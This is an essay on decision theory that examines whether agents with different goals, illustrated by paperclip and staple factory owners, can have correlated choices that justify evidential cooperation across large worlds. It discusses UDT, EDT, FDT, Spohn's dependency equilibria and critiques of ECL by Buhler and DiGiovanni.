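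McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the revised version in formulas. For every possible map f from inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

The sum runs over possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The algorithm finds the map f* with the highest total before it processes any input, and when it receives X, it returns f*(X).

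In the factory example, the agent's goal is part of the input. Each map then assigns one action to an agent who wants paperclips and one to an agent who wants staples. There are four maps, and the last column of the table gives each one's average result for someone who thinks she is equally likely to turn out to want paperclips or staples.

| Map | Paperclips (Alice's ranking) | Staples (Bob's ranking) | Average |
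|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Alice keeps, Bob helps | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Alice helps, Bob keeps | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Both keep | 2 | 2 | 2 |

McAllister's formula has a single utility function, U. If Alice supplies hers, the best map is the one in which she keeps and Bob helps, with 8 paperclips and no staples. If Bob supplies his, the best map is the reverse. Each does their part of the map they rank highest, so both keep, and they end up with 2 each. The revision that lets copies coordinate doesn't help Alice and Bob, because they rank the maps differently.

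Mutual help follows if we hold D's neutrality fixed while Alice considers what D might return. A neutral procedure can't return a map that favours paperclips over staples, so only "both help" and "both keep" remain, and both agents rank mutual help higher. But the strict view doesn't let us hold D's neutrality fixed, so Alice can consider any map and will choose the one that gives her 8.

The other way to get mutual help is to rank the maps by the last column, as someone would who didn't yet know her own goal. Mutual help then scores 6 and the one-sided maps score 4. Unlike Alice's own calculation, this average needs a rate of exchange between the two goods. Let w be the weight on paperclips and 1 − w the weight on staples, where each weight combines the probability of having that goal with how much a unit of the good counts. Mutual help scores 6 for any w, and the two one-sided maps score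 8w and 8(1 − w), so mutual help is best when w lies between 1/4 and 3/4. People can therefore disagree a fair amount about the rate and still rank mutual help first, as long as neither good has more than three times the weight of the other.

### Ranking maps before having a goal

Alice knows her goal, so ranking maps as if she didn't needs a justification. Followers of UDT do something similar with facts. In Dai's example, counterfactual mugging, an agent has $100 and a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the money on heads. An agent that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, while one that refuses ends up with $100 either way. A follower of UDT pays even after seeing heads, because it chose the map with the best average payoff and doesn't re-rank the maps when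 it learns the result.

That agent's loss on heads is in return for a gain by its own utility function, whereas Alice's loss is in return for staples, which have no value under hers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it is also rational to act as though one had. But in their cases the agent has the same goals before and after she learns the facts. Before Alice wanted paperclips, she either didn't exist or wanted something else, and it isn't clear why a commitment from that time should bind her now.

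The selfish twins seem to need the same manoeuvre, which is a problem for critics. Suppose again that the twins are in numbered rooms and each chooses a policy that covers both numbers. If the twin in room 1 ranks policies by how much money reaches room 1, the best is "defect in room 1, cooperate in room 2", which brings her $1,001,000. The twin in room 2 prefers the reverse. If each follows her preferred policy, both defect and get $1,000 each. "Cooperate in either room" ranks highest only if each twin ranks the policies as she would have before she saw her number, when she would have expected $1,000,000 from it and an average of $500,500 from the one-sided policies. So anyone who relies on policies to make numbered twins cooperate is already asking them to set aside something they know about themselves.

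Dai returned to this difficulty in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, where it is the first of several open problems. Dai points out that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent that has them would, on reflection, want to change them. UDT avoids the problem only because its utility function ranks whole histories and can't refer to "me". Humans seem to have indexical values, though, and Dai doesn't know what to do about that. If we describe the selfish twins in UDT's terms, one cares about the money in room 1 and the other about the money in room 2, and their goals differ in the same way that Alice's and Bob's do.

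A commenter suggests a way out for copies, arguing that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so a person who doesn't is irrational. The commenter compares the case to hyperbolic discounting, in which a person prefers early rewards so strongly that the plans she makes today look wrong to her tomorrow. In both cases, versions of one person disagree about values and ought to negotiate a settlement. This is plausible for twins who began as one person, since that person could have expected to become either of them. It doesn't help Alice and Bob, who never had a common earlier self. It also doesn't obviously help the psychological twins, whom Yudkowsky and Soares describe as reasoning alike without saying how they came to do so.

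Alice might instead justify the average by its results. If she and Bob both rank maps by the average, she gets 6 paperclips, and if neither does, she gets 2. If only she does, she helps while Bob keeps, and she gets none. These are the same payoffs as for helping, so the average is worth adopting only if whether Bob adopts it depends on whether she does. This justification therefore can't explain why their choices are dependent, because it already assumes that they are.

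A comment under Dai's 2009 post shifts the question from the agents to their designers. Two people each design an AI that will face a series of solitary problems and then play a single prisoner's dilemma against the other's AI. Neither program can read the other's source code, and each designer receives their own AI's total score. According to the comment, if the designers would themselves defect in a single game, they should make their AIs defect too, even if that means writing an exception into an otherwise updateless algorithm. A further comment proposes a rule without exceptions, under which the AI does whatever its creator, given unlimited time, would have entered for its situation in a giant table. Such a table is a map, and the designer ranks maps by a goal they already have. The designers still have to decide what to enter for the last game, and if they reason alike, they are in the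 same position as Alice and Bob.

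## The view that dependence is a matter of evidence

The strict view and the shared-procedure view disagree about whether Alice and Bob compute the same function. On the evidential view, Alice can leave that question open. She only needs to know how probable Bob's help is if she helps, and how probable it is if she doesn't. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, define an act's evidential expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, on the assumption that the agent performs the act, and adding up the results. For the two factories, this makes p and q conditional probabilities:

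p = P(Bob helps | Alice helps), q = P(Bob helps | Alice keeps), c = p − q.

Alice can work out p and q from the probabilities she gives to each pair of choices before she decides. Suppose those probabilities are as follows.

| | Bob helps | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice helps | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Alice keeps | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Alice thinks she will help with probability 0.5 and that both she and Bob will help with probability 0.35, so p is 0.7. In the same way, q is 0.3, so c is 0.4, above the threshold of 1/3. The calculation doesn't require Alice and Bob to share a function or a goal, only to be alike in something that affects whether they help.

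### How agents with different goals become correlated

Suppose Alice and Bob learned decision theory from similar teachers, and both courses contained an argument for helping distant reasoners. Alice doesn't know whether people with this training find the argument convincing when they think it through, and gives it a probability of 1/2. If they do, each of the two helps with probability 0.9, and if they don't, each helps with probability 0.1. If Alice helps, she should be 90% confident that the argument convinces such people, so

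p = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and, by the same reasoning, q is 0.18. The degree of dependence is 0.64, although one of them wants paperclips and the other staples.

A difference in goals may still matter, because people who love staples might respond to the argument differently. If Bob's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, p falls to 0.66 and q rises to 0.34. Then c is 0.32, just under the threshold, so Alice should keep her factory on paperclips. In this model, c is the effect of the argument's persuasiveness on Alice's choice, 0.8, times its effect on Bob's, 0.4. So a difference in goals lowers c without necessarily making it 0. How much it lowers c depends on how people's goals affect their reasoning, which Alice can't learn from decision theory alone.

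The teachers aren't essential, because anything that makes Alice's choice evidence about Bob's is enough. The same argument might occur to both of them independently, or both might tend to follow abstract arguments to strange conclusions.

### Common causes and shared functions

Now suppose that a mineral in the water of both their home towns makes people generous, whatever they think about decision theory. If Alice helps, that is evidence that the mineral has affected both her and Bob. A follower of EDT takes this correlation into account when she chooses. A follower of FDT doesn't, for the same reason that she refuses to pay when she gets the termite letter. When she imagines her decision function returning something else, the water in Bob's town stays the same in the imagined situation, and so does his choice.

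A shared education in decision theory is harder to classify. It is a common cause of both choices, but for FDT what matters is whether the education left both pupils with the same procedure. If it did, they are like two calculators from one factory. The factory explains why they work alike, but each answer now depends on the function that both compute. If the teachers instead drilled their pupils to help without giving reasons, Bob's choice depends on the drill, and a different output from Alice's function would not change it. To tell which is the case, one can ask what Bob would do if the argument for helping were invalid but his lessons had been exactly the same. His choice would change along with Alice's if he works through the argument, but not if he is reciting.

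Most educations probably do some of both. Suppose Alice is 25% confident that Bob will solve the problem by the same steps as she does, in which case his answer is sure to match hers. Otherwise he will follow habits from his lessons, which give a c of only 0.2. If Alice follows EDT, c is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, so she helps. If she follows FDT, c is at most 0.25, so she keeps. On the strict view, c is 0 even if Bob follows the same steps, because he applies them to a different goal.

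Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, discusses agents who have never interacted, even indirectly. He suggests that the dependence between them could be logical and need no common cause, or that the similarity of their algorithms and situations could count as an abstract common cause. The second description fits FDT quite well, since the agent's graph contains a variable for the function's output, on which both choices depend. EDT and FDT therefore disagree about common causes only when Alice's deliberation is one of the effects, as with the mineral, and agree when her deliberation computes the common source itself.

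### What Alice learns from her own choice

Correlations due to habit or temperament may disappear when Alice knows herself well. Philosophers raise this point about the smoking lesion and call it the tickle defence. If the lesion causes smoking by making people want to smoke, a woman who has already noticed this desire learns nothing more about the lesion from lighting a cigarette. Similarly, suppose Alice discovers by introspection that the argument for helping convinces people with her training. She is now 90% sure that Bob will help, whatever she does. So p and q are both 0.9, c is 0, and she keeps. If Bob is equally reflective, he does the same, and each gets 2.

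A defender of the evidential view can reply that Alice may know her rules and her inclinations without knowing her decision, just as someone can know the rules of multiplication without knowing what 4871 × 3906 is. Her choice gives her no new evidence about her temperament, but she doesn't know what her rules imply for this case until she finishes deliberating, so her choice is still evidence about anyone else who applies them.

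This reply relies on interpreting probabilities as beliefs. If two programs each return a fixed output, each output has probability 1 and so does the pair, so the outputs are statistically independent. They correlate only in the beliefs of someone who doesn't yet know what the programs will return. Treutlein accordingly interprets the probabilities in his model as the agents' beliefs. He points out that if the agents literally chose at random, their choices would be independent unless some device correlated across the universe did the randomising.

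The more Alice knows about herself, the closer the evidential view comes to the view that agents are linked by a shared procedure. The two still differ for people who don't fully understand their own motives. On the evidential view, such people can have a reason to help that they would lose by understanding themselves better, which is an uncomfortable result.

The evidential view has an advantage over FDT here. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* describes the need to model logically impossible worlds as a big challenge for FDT. An EDT agent only conditions on an output that, for all she knows, is the actual one. But she still needs some way to arrive at the conditional probabilities.

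### Where degrees come from

It isn't obvious how a link between two calculations could be a matter of degree. Suppose an oracle could tell us which pairs of outputs are possible together for any two algorithms and the situations they face. If we specify both algorithms completely, they are either logically identical or not, and the link is all or nothing. Intermediate values of c then come from Alice's uncertainty about which algorithm Bob runs, what situation he is in, and what the oracle would answer.

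In the first table above, for example, Alice might be 40% confident that Bob's choice is tied to hers and 60% confident that it is independent of hers and he helps half the time. Then p is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and q is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, as before. So a c of 0.4 can mean either a weak link or a 40% chance of a perfect one. Treutlein's model treats doubts about similarity in much the same way, as part of an agent's beliefs about which other agents exist.

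One problem with this picture is that nobody knows how to work out the oracle's answers. Another is that if only identical algorithms count as linked, humans might not be linked to anyone. The picture may also be too simple. If Bob reasons as Alice does but demands a stronger case before he helps, he never helps unless she would, and the oracle would rule out only one of the four pairs of choices. Alice would know that q is 0, but p could be anything from 0 to 1, so she would still have to estimate how strongly their choices are linked.

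### Whether anyone can be wrong about c

A more serious worry is that the oracle's questions may have no correct answers. Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other's source code. Neither can simply run the other, since Bob's program might be running hers, which would be running his, and so on without end. Alice has to rely on rules of thumb. For instance, she might infer from the two programs' similar structure that they will probably return the same answer.

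She learned these rules by making guesses about mathematics, checking the answers and keeping the rules that worked. That process tests her beliefs about what is true much more than her beliefs about what would be true if a program returned something it doesn't return. Two reasoners can therefore agree on every fact that either can check and still assign different values to c, with neither shown to be wrong.

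In the factory case, suppose that Alice puts p at 0.7 and q at 0.3, while Bob's corresponding figures for her are 0.6 and 0.4. Alice's c is 0.4 and Bob's is 0.2, so she helps and he keeps. She gets no paperclips and he gets 8 staples. If they later found out what had happened, neither would have to admit a mistake, because Alice thought there was a 30% chance that Bob would keep if she helped, and Bob thought there was a 40% chance that Alice would help if he kept. Neither can check the figure for the option they didn't take.

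Estimates that are too low are especially hard to correct. If Alice underestimates p, she keeps, and never finds out what Bob does when she helps. This can happen even to logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them over time. Two of them can keep defecting against each other even as their beliefs about actual mathematics become arbitrarily accurate. If they sometimes cooperated at random, they could discover that cooperation works, but random defections could also end existing cooperation. Distant agents couldn't use this remedy, because they never observe each other.

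Communication might not solve the problem either. If Bob's program sends the message "If you help, I will", Alice learns only that it sends that message. To infer what it will do if she helps, she needs the same rules of thumb that were in dispute.

How much this matters depends on whether good reasoners end up with the same rules. They probably do for near-copies, since almost any rule that works in mathematics would predict that two nearly identical programs behave alike. Reasoners are less likely to agree about programs that differ in design and goals. As programs become more complex, the number of ways they could affect one another may grow much faster than the number of available tests. Alice and Bob are therefore more exposed to the problem than the psychological twins are. Switching to FDT wouldn't help, because Alice would still need to know what Bob would do if her function returned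 something else.

### Dependency equilibria

*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) defines a game-theoretic equilibrium that fits the evidential view, for players whose choices may depend on each other. A joint distribution represents the players' beliefs by giving a probability to each pair of choices. It is a dependency equilibrium if every act with positive probability maximizes the conditional expected utility of the player choosing it.

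In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are independent and neither can gain by changing their own choice while the other's stays the same. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows the choices to be correlated, for example because a mediator draws a pair of acts and privately tells each player their part. But a player who considers departing from their part still holds fixed the probabilities of the other player's acts. Both concepts therefore allow only mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma. In Spohn's concept, by contrast, a player who considers a different act also uses different probabilities for what the other player does.

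If the distribution gives an act no probability, the probabilities conditional on that act are undefined. Spohn therefore requires a sequence of distributions that approaches the equilibrium, in which every pair of choices has some probability, and compares the acts in the limit. For the two factories, one distribution in such a sequence could be

| | Bob helps | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice helps | 0.9898 | 0.0001 |
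| Alice keeps | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

If Alice helps, Bob almost certainly helps, and she expects nearly 6 paperclips. If she keeps, which is improbable, Bob helps with a probability of about 0.01, and she expects about 2.06. As the probability that both keep shrinks towards 0, and the probabilities of the mixed pairs shrink faster still, these expected values approach 6 and 2, so mutual help is a dependency equilibrium. This also follows from Spohn's general result that any pair of definite choices at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Here the Nash equilibrium is for both to keep, which gives them 2 each.

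There are also equilibria in which Alice and Bob might each either help or keep. Since both of Alice's acts have positive probability, they must have the same expected payoff for her, so 6p = 2 + 6q and c = 1/3. For example, suppose the probability is 1/3 that both help, 1/3 that both keep, and 1/6 for each mixed pair. Then p is 2/3 and q is 1/3, and Alice expects 4 paperclips whether she helps or keeps.

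The players can have any utility functions, and their situations needn't be symmetric. Spohn considers this an advantage over the "mirror principle" that people in the same decision situation act in the same way, because it is hard to see how that principle applies when the situations differ. But the concept doesn't imply that Alice should help. Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so both keeping qualifies too. The concept also assumes that the players share one joint distribution. Treutlein, who extends it to players who are unsure of each other's goals, considers this assumption too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation brings their beliefs together. The assumption is even harder to justify if there is no fact about c for them to converge on.

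Spohn first thought of the concept 24 years before this paper, but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense, since it seems to require that each choice cause the other. He answers that an agent's beliefs and desires cause her action, and that something earlier may jointly cause both players' beliefs and desires, so the players are "entangled" without any causal loop. They can maintain the entanglement and cooperate, or break it and defect. To represent this, he proposes models in which an agent reasons about her own decision situation, an approach he traces to Eells (1982). He only sketches this defence, and its weak point is the freedom to break the entanglement. If Alice could break it alone while Bob went on helping, she would get 8, and the entanglement would give her no reason to help.

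### A twin with the opposite goal

A perfect correlation doesn't help agents who have nothing to trade. Suppose that Alice wants as many paperclips as possible, while Bob reasons just as she does but wants as few as possible. Each can add or destroy 2 paperclips. If each pursues their own goal, Alice adds 2 and Bob destroys 2. If each helps the other, Alice destroys 2 and Bob adds 2. The total number of paperclips stays the same either way. With c at 1, Alice can infer from her own choice exactly what Bob will do, but she has no reason to prefer helping.

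Making one of them more powerful doesn't create a bargain. Suppose Bob can add or destroy 6 paperclips. If both help, the world gains 4 paperclips, and if both pursue their own goals, it loses 4. Helping costs Alice 4 and Bob's help is worth 12 to her, so her threshold is 1/3. Helping costs Bob 12 and Alice's help is worth 4 to him, so his threshold is 3, which no degree of dependence can reach. One threshold is always the inverse of the other, so they can't both be below 1. If both began by believing that their choices must match, Alice would help and Bob would not, so the belief would be false and would fail Armstrong's test for self-confirming linkings.

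Spohn finds the same pattern in Matching Pennies, where two players each pick a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. Any probability of matching from 0 to 1 gives a dependency equilibrium. Dependence changes how often each player wins, but it doesn't make both better off. If the coins match with probability 0.8, one player wins 80% of the time and the other 20%.

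In MacAskill and colleagues' "Evil Twin" case, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $20,000 in box B only if she predicted that you would leave behind box A, which holds $10,000. You will give the money to an effective charity. Your own donation has an evidential expected value of $19,800 if you take only box B and $10,200 if you take both boxes, a difference of $9,600. But your evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, always chooses as you do, and donates to an "anti-charity", where each dollar cancels one of yours. This reduces the advantage of taking one box to $4,800. By the same arithmetic, a second such twin would reduce it to nothing, and a third would make taking both boxes better by $4,800.

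If Alice and the original Bob tend to choose differently, c is negative, and Alice's helping makes Bob's help less probable. Alice then has no reason to help, even though each would still prefer mutual help to what they get on their own.

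## The view that dependence is mostly confined to agents with the same goals

On the evidential view, a difference in goals lowers c by an amount Alice has to estimate. Some people who accept this kind of reasoning think the amount is usually so large that she can ignore Bob. Jim Buhler makes the case against ECL in a June 2023 post. He doesn't doubt that, in theory, anyone should cooperate with distant agents whose decisions are linked to their own. But he thinks the agents linked to a given person mostly want either what she already wants or things she can't predict, so ECL gives her no reason to change what she does.

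ECL would not change what agents do if they were linked only to others with the same goals. Suppose Alice wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, and is linked only to people who share that goal. She helps them best by making paperclips, and they do the same, so everyone acts as they would have without ECL.

When Buhler published the piece, he warned that it did not necessarily reflect his current views and that a better version of the argument had superseded it. That version is *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, by DiGiovanni (2025), a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans and early AIs, and probably of advanced superintelligences too. DiGiovanni also sketches a model of decision-making in which agents should plausibly expect to be much more correlated with those who share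 their values than with those who don't. The Center lists the post under December 2025, but Buhler cites it as a 2023 piece that appeared in 2024. DiGiovanni later linked to it, saying it "basically holds up".

### What a link requires

Buhler calls two agents "decision-entangled" when, in a particular situation, one agent's decision is evidence of the other's. He treats agents as either entangled or not, and explains in an appendix that Alice's credence in a complete link can then serve as c.

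On his account, a link has three requirements.

- The agents' decision theories are compatible. If someone tells a follower of CDT and a follower of EDT that their decisions are linked, the first defects and the second cooperates, so their decisions weren't linked after all.
- The agents form beliefs in similar ways. Given the same information, they come to the same view about whether they are linked.
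- The agents have had compatible evidence. Even people who think alike will disagree about the link if they have learned very different things.

Two followers of EDT can easily fail to meet the three requirements. Suppose Alice thinks that any two followers of EDT are linked, while Bob thinks that they must have much more in common. Alice then chooses to help and Bob chooses to keep, although they follow the same theory. Buhler thinks people underestimate how contrived a situation has to be before all three requirements hold.

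In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni makes a related point about AIs that bargain with one another. Two agents may share the same decision theory as an ideal and still differ in how they model the problem, which evidence about each other they consider important, and how they approximate ideal reasoning about probabilities. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni therefore treats a decision procedure as the whole process that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice. This is broader than the function in FDT's formula, which takes the agent's beliefs as given.

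One can object that how agents arrive at their beliefs shouldn't matter. Suppose Alice and Bob use different methods and evidence but reach exactly the same beliefs, and apply the same decision rule to them. One of these beliefs is that they share their beliefs and their rule. If they follow EDT or FDT, each should help. Similar minds and evidence make this situation more likely, but once the agents are in it, how they reached their beliefs doesn't change what they should do.

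A defender of the longer list can reply that believing in a link doesn't create one. Suppose Bob is a machine that always helps. If Alice believes that their decisions are linked, both will help, but only by coincidence. If she had kept, he would still have helped, and she would have had 8 paperclips instead of 6. On this account, whether a link exists depends on what Bob would do if Alice came to think that she should keep, and that depends on how each of them arrived at their beliefs.

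The machine doesn't refute the objection, because Alice's belief that it shares her rule is false. When the beliefs are true, the objection seems right. When an agent following FDT supposes that her function gives a different output, she keeps her beliefs fixed, so she doesn't need to ask what Bob would do if she believed something else.

But the objection assumes that Alice has settled her beliefs before she starts to decide. In the two-factory case, the rule is simple arithmetic: help if c is above 1/3. Followers of EDT will hardly disagree about that, so if they act differently, it will be because they estimate c differently. When Alice finds that she is going to help, she therefore learns mostly about her own way of estimating c. This is evidence about Bob only if he estimates c in a similar way. If their estimates come from unrelated habits of thought, c is 0 even though they share the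 rule. So Buhler is right to count the forming of beliefs, except in thought experiments that supply the beliefs.

### The argument from shared origins

For ECL to change what Alice does, Buhler says, three things have to be true.

- A non-trivial number of the agents linked to her have goals that differ from hers.
- She can find out what those goals are and how common each of them is among the linked agents. She needs to know enough to work out a compromise between their goals and hers, or at least some useful rules of thumb.
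- She knows of actions that serve the compromise better than simply pursuing her own goals would.

He focuses on whether she can find out the goals. He grants that we have some minor clues about what the superrational agents in existence want, so she could find out if the agents linked to her were a fair sample of them. He denies that they are, for the following reasons.

- If two agents' decisions are linked, the cause is most likely a shared origin, such as shared experiences, genes or architecture. It is much less likely that they came to reason alike independently.
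- An origin that links two agents' decisions probably also has a large influence on what they value.
- So if an agent is linked to Alice, that is strong evidence that its goals are not those of a superrational agent picked at random.

Buhler thinks the claim about values is obviously true but expects resistance to the claim about origins, which he defends with a comparison. Alice has just had lunch and plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against two opponents. One is Alice as she was before lunch, and the other is a superrational agent picked at random from anywhere in a very large universe, with no origin in common with her. He hopes the reader will confidently say that the earlier Alice is more likely to be linked to her. He adds an analogy from biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor. Unrelated species do sometimes evolve the same features,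 but much less often.

He also considers a weaker version of the sampling assumption, that only the linked agents who *don't* share Alice's goals are a fair sample. He replies that each of them must have become linked by one of a few narrow paths. It would be very surprising if superrational agents with every sort of goal were about equally likely to take those paths.

### Near-copies and strangers

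The lunch comparison concerns how likely a given agent is to be linked to Alice, whereas Buhler's premise concerns how likely an agent linked to Alice is to share her origins. These probabilities can differ greatly if there are enough strangers. Suppose an agent with origins like Alice's has a 1/2 chance of being linked to her and a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance, but there are ten million strangers for each agent with origins like hers. Then for every half a link we expect with agents of similar origins, we should expect ten with strangers, so about 95% of the agents linked to her would be strangers. If a stranger's chance were one in a trillion, almost none of them would be. Nobody knows the real figures, and we can't infer them from the intuition about lunch.

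The analogy with animals has the same weakness. Animals on Earth have common ancestors, so an exact lookalike here is almost certainly a relative. But most of a sparrow's lookalikes across a vast universe might be unrelated to it.

It is also unclear what counts as a shared origin. ECL is not about partners like Alice before lunch. Even a perfect duplicate of Alice in a remote galaxy has her own parents and her own history, so the two literally came to be alike independently. "Shared origins" must therefore mean origins of the same kind. On that reading, Buhler's claim is that agents linked to Alice mostly have histories that resemble hers. This is plausible if a link requires a great many details to match, but much less so if it requires only a few.

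Strangers are also more likely to reason alike if something pushes them towards the same methods. DiGiovanni grants that arbitrarily capable agents probably converge on the best methods for many kinds of problem. But in bargaining, which method works best depends on whom one expects to meet. Agents who have dealt with different counterparts may end up with different procedures, which weakens the logical dependence between their decisions. DiGiovanni also doubts that competition favours acausal decision theories, because followers of CDT can commit in advance to any policy that would benefit them.

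DiGiovanni had AI bargaining in mind, but much of this applies to distant cooperation. Whether an agent benefits from helping unknown reasoners also depends on who they are. Agents can't learn by trial and error that helping is beneficial, because those who help never see the benefit. They would have to converge through argument, as Yudkowsky and Soares's two species do when they independently adopt the same decision theory. If people from unconnected intellectual traditions had each worked out and accepted the superrational argument, that would be some evidence for this kind of convergence. The long disagreement among well-informed people about Newcomb's problem is evidence against it, at least for reasoners at our level of ability.

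### Whether goals go with reasoning

Proponents of ECL start from the opposite premise, that goals and ways of reasoning about decisions vary more or less independently. If so, the agents who reason as Alice does have all sorts of goals, and there is plenty to trade. Proponents defend the premise partly by arguing that what an agent counts as a reward makes no difference to the arithmetic, the same neutrality that the renaming argument relies on. This shows that two agents with different goals *can* reason alike, but not how often they do.

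Proponents also appeal to observation. Among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, some people who share values disagree strongly about decision theory, and some who agree about decision theory disagree strongly about values. This evidence is informal and comes from one small community. More seriously, it concerns only one aspect of reasoning at a time. Even if each aspect of a person's reasoning were only loosely connected to her goals, nearly everyone who matched her in *all* of them might still share her goals.

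In a simple model, 1% of reasoners share Alice's goal. Each of her habits of reasoning is 1.5 times as common among reasoners who share her goal as among those who don't, and within each group the habits are statistically independent. Each habit that has to match then multiplies by 1.5 the odds that a matching reasoner shares her goal.

| Habits that must match | Matching agents who share Alice's goal |
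|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 97% |

A survey of one habit would find almost no connection with goals in any of these cases. So proponents can be right about what they have observed even if Buhler is right that linked agents mostly share their goals. Whether they do depends on how much two agents must have in common to be linked. If following the outline of one argument is enough to link Alice and Bob, nearly everyone linked to her wants something other than paperclips, but if they have to match in twenty respects, she can expect to find hardly anyone to trade with.

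The model probably overstates the effect, because habits of reasoning tend to occur together. Someone who enjoys formal arguments is also more likely to follow them to odd conclusions and to have heard of decision theory. If the twenty habits amounted to only four independent ones, the share would be about 5% instead of 97%.

Buhler's claim that the same origins shape reasoning and values needs a similar qualification, because different parts of a person's history can shape each. Alice may have loved paperclips since childhood and learned to reason about distant agents from a book she read at 25. Bob could have read the same book after a childhood devoted to staples. A programmer could also copy a program and change only its goal, producing two agents with the same origin and way of reasoning but different goals. The claim is a reasonable generalisation about creatures whose goals and reasoning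 develop together, but what matters for ECL is how strongly the two are connected.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni suggests that rational agents fall into several clusters according to how they reason, and that only agents in the same cluster can predict one another accurately from similarity alone. This leaves open whether a cluster can contain agents with different goals. If it can, those agents have something to trade.

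Researchers could measure the connection, at least in people. They could ask many volunteers to work through unfamiliar decision problems, record their steps and answers, and ask separately what each volunteer most wants to achieve. They could then check whether pairs who reason more alike are also more likely to share goals. It would support Buhler if the chance of a shared goal rose steeply with similarity in reasoning, and the proponents if it stayed about the same. But no two volunteers would be as alike as the distant agents that ECL relies on, so applying the result to ECL would mean extrapolating a long way.

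### Fragile links

Buhler emphasizes how easily a link can break. Alice may draw different conclusions from the same information on two different days, depending on her mood or on the status, appearance and voice of the person who tells her. So even two versions of Alice may fail to reach linked beliefs. Buhler says that he himself, on an ambitious day, would look for the conditions of a link, estimate how likely they are to hold, and do the calculation. On another day, he would start from a strong presumption that there is no link, decide that looking for exceptions wasn't worth his time, and defect.

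Fragility makes links rarer, but it doesn't confine them to agents with the same goals, because it applies to near-copies as well as strangers. It also weakens the lunch comparison, since a meal can easily change a person's mood. Fragility would favour Buhler's conclusion if it required two agents to match in many respects that go with their goals, like the habits in the table. An agent would have to match Alice in more ways to be linked to her, but most of these, such as mood and tone of voice, have little to do with whether it wants paperclips.

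A fragile link can still give an agent reason to help. Suppose Alice knows that she is thinking the problem through today. Bob would reach the same answer if he thought it through, but he does so only half the time and otherwise keeps. If Alice helps, there is a 1/2 chance that Bob helps. If she thinks it through and keeps, he keeps either way. So p is 1/2, q is 0, and c is 1/2, which is enough for her to help in the two-factory case. If Bob thought it through less than a third of the time, she should keep.

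An experimenter could easily measure how unstable people's answers are by putting the same unfamiliar dilemma to the same people several weeks apart, with a different person presenting it each time. If most of them gave the same answer twice, Buhler would be exaggerating. If their answers changed almost at random, c would be low even between near-copies, which would be a serious problem for ECL whatever the connection between goals and reasoning. The split among Hofstadter's friends is suggestive, but he asked each of them only once, so we can't tell how much of it came from lasting differences between them and how much from the day they answered.

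### Goals that Alice can't predict

Buhler allows that some of the agents linked to Alice may have goals unlike hers, but he thinks she couldn't work out what those goals are. She would have to trace all the paths that could lead an agent to be linked with her, which would take extremely accurate and resource-intensive simulations. If she relied on cruder ones, she would be more likely to end up a "sucker" than to gain from trade. He therefore recommends that people assume ECL makes no difference to their priorities until someone produces solid evidence that it does, and he doubts that anyone will.

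We can calculate how inaccurate the guesses must be for this argument to work. Suppose Alice and Bob each know that the other's factory is like their own, but have to guess which good the other wants. Each guess is right with probability h. Bob's help is then worth 6h paperclips to Alice on average instead of 6, and she still gives up 2 by helping, so she should help if h × c is greater than 1/3. Even with a perfect link (c = 1), the guesses have to be right more than a third of the time. If there are four equally likely goods, h is 1/4, and mutual help gives each of them an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 they get by keeping. But if the best guess is right 40% of the time, they get 2.4. So Buhler has to show that predictions would be too unreliable for the gains on offer, not just that they would be unreliable, and larger gains reduce the accuracy needed.

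Proponents of ECL suggest that we start by finding out what people on Earth want, giving extra weight to the goals of those who find the superrational argument persuasive, and favouring projects that are good for almost any set of goals. Buhler replies that the agents linked to Alice aren't a fair sample of such people, and that he doesn't expect any obvious easy gains.

His two conclusions about linked agents, that they share Alice's goals or that their goals are unpredictable, are hard to support with the same evidence. If origins shape goals strongly, agents with histories like Alice's want roughly what people with her background want, which she can observe. If origins shape goals weakly, the linked agents are closer to a fair sample of superrational agents in general, and he grants that we know a little about those. For the goals to be unpredictable, the influence of origins must be somewhere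 in between, as it would be if goals depended on chance events in each agent's life. A version of Alice might love staples because of a single conversation at the age of fifteen, and no amount of knowledge about Alice would reveal it.

Identical twins who grew up together would give some indication of how common this is, because some of them come to care about different things even though they have nearly the same origins. If twins who differ usually have goals that other people from their background share, Alice could make a fair guess at what her distant counterparts want. If the differences follow no pattern, Buhler's pessimism would be justified for creatures like us.

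## Which choices correspond when situations differ

Because the two factories are mirror images, Alice can easily interpret "he does the same as I do" to mean that each makes what the other wants. Few agents with different goals are so closely matched. Suppose Bob has no factory, only enough wire for 10 paperclips, 10 staples or any mixture of the two, while Alice can still make 2 paperclips or 6 staples. If she makes staples, it is unclear how many paperclips Bob has to make to be doing the same. Even if their choices were certain to match, she would gain from any number above 2 and he would gain from any number below 6. Renaming the goods no longer shows which choices correspond, because their payoff tables differ in more than names.

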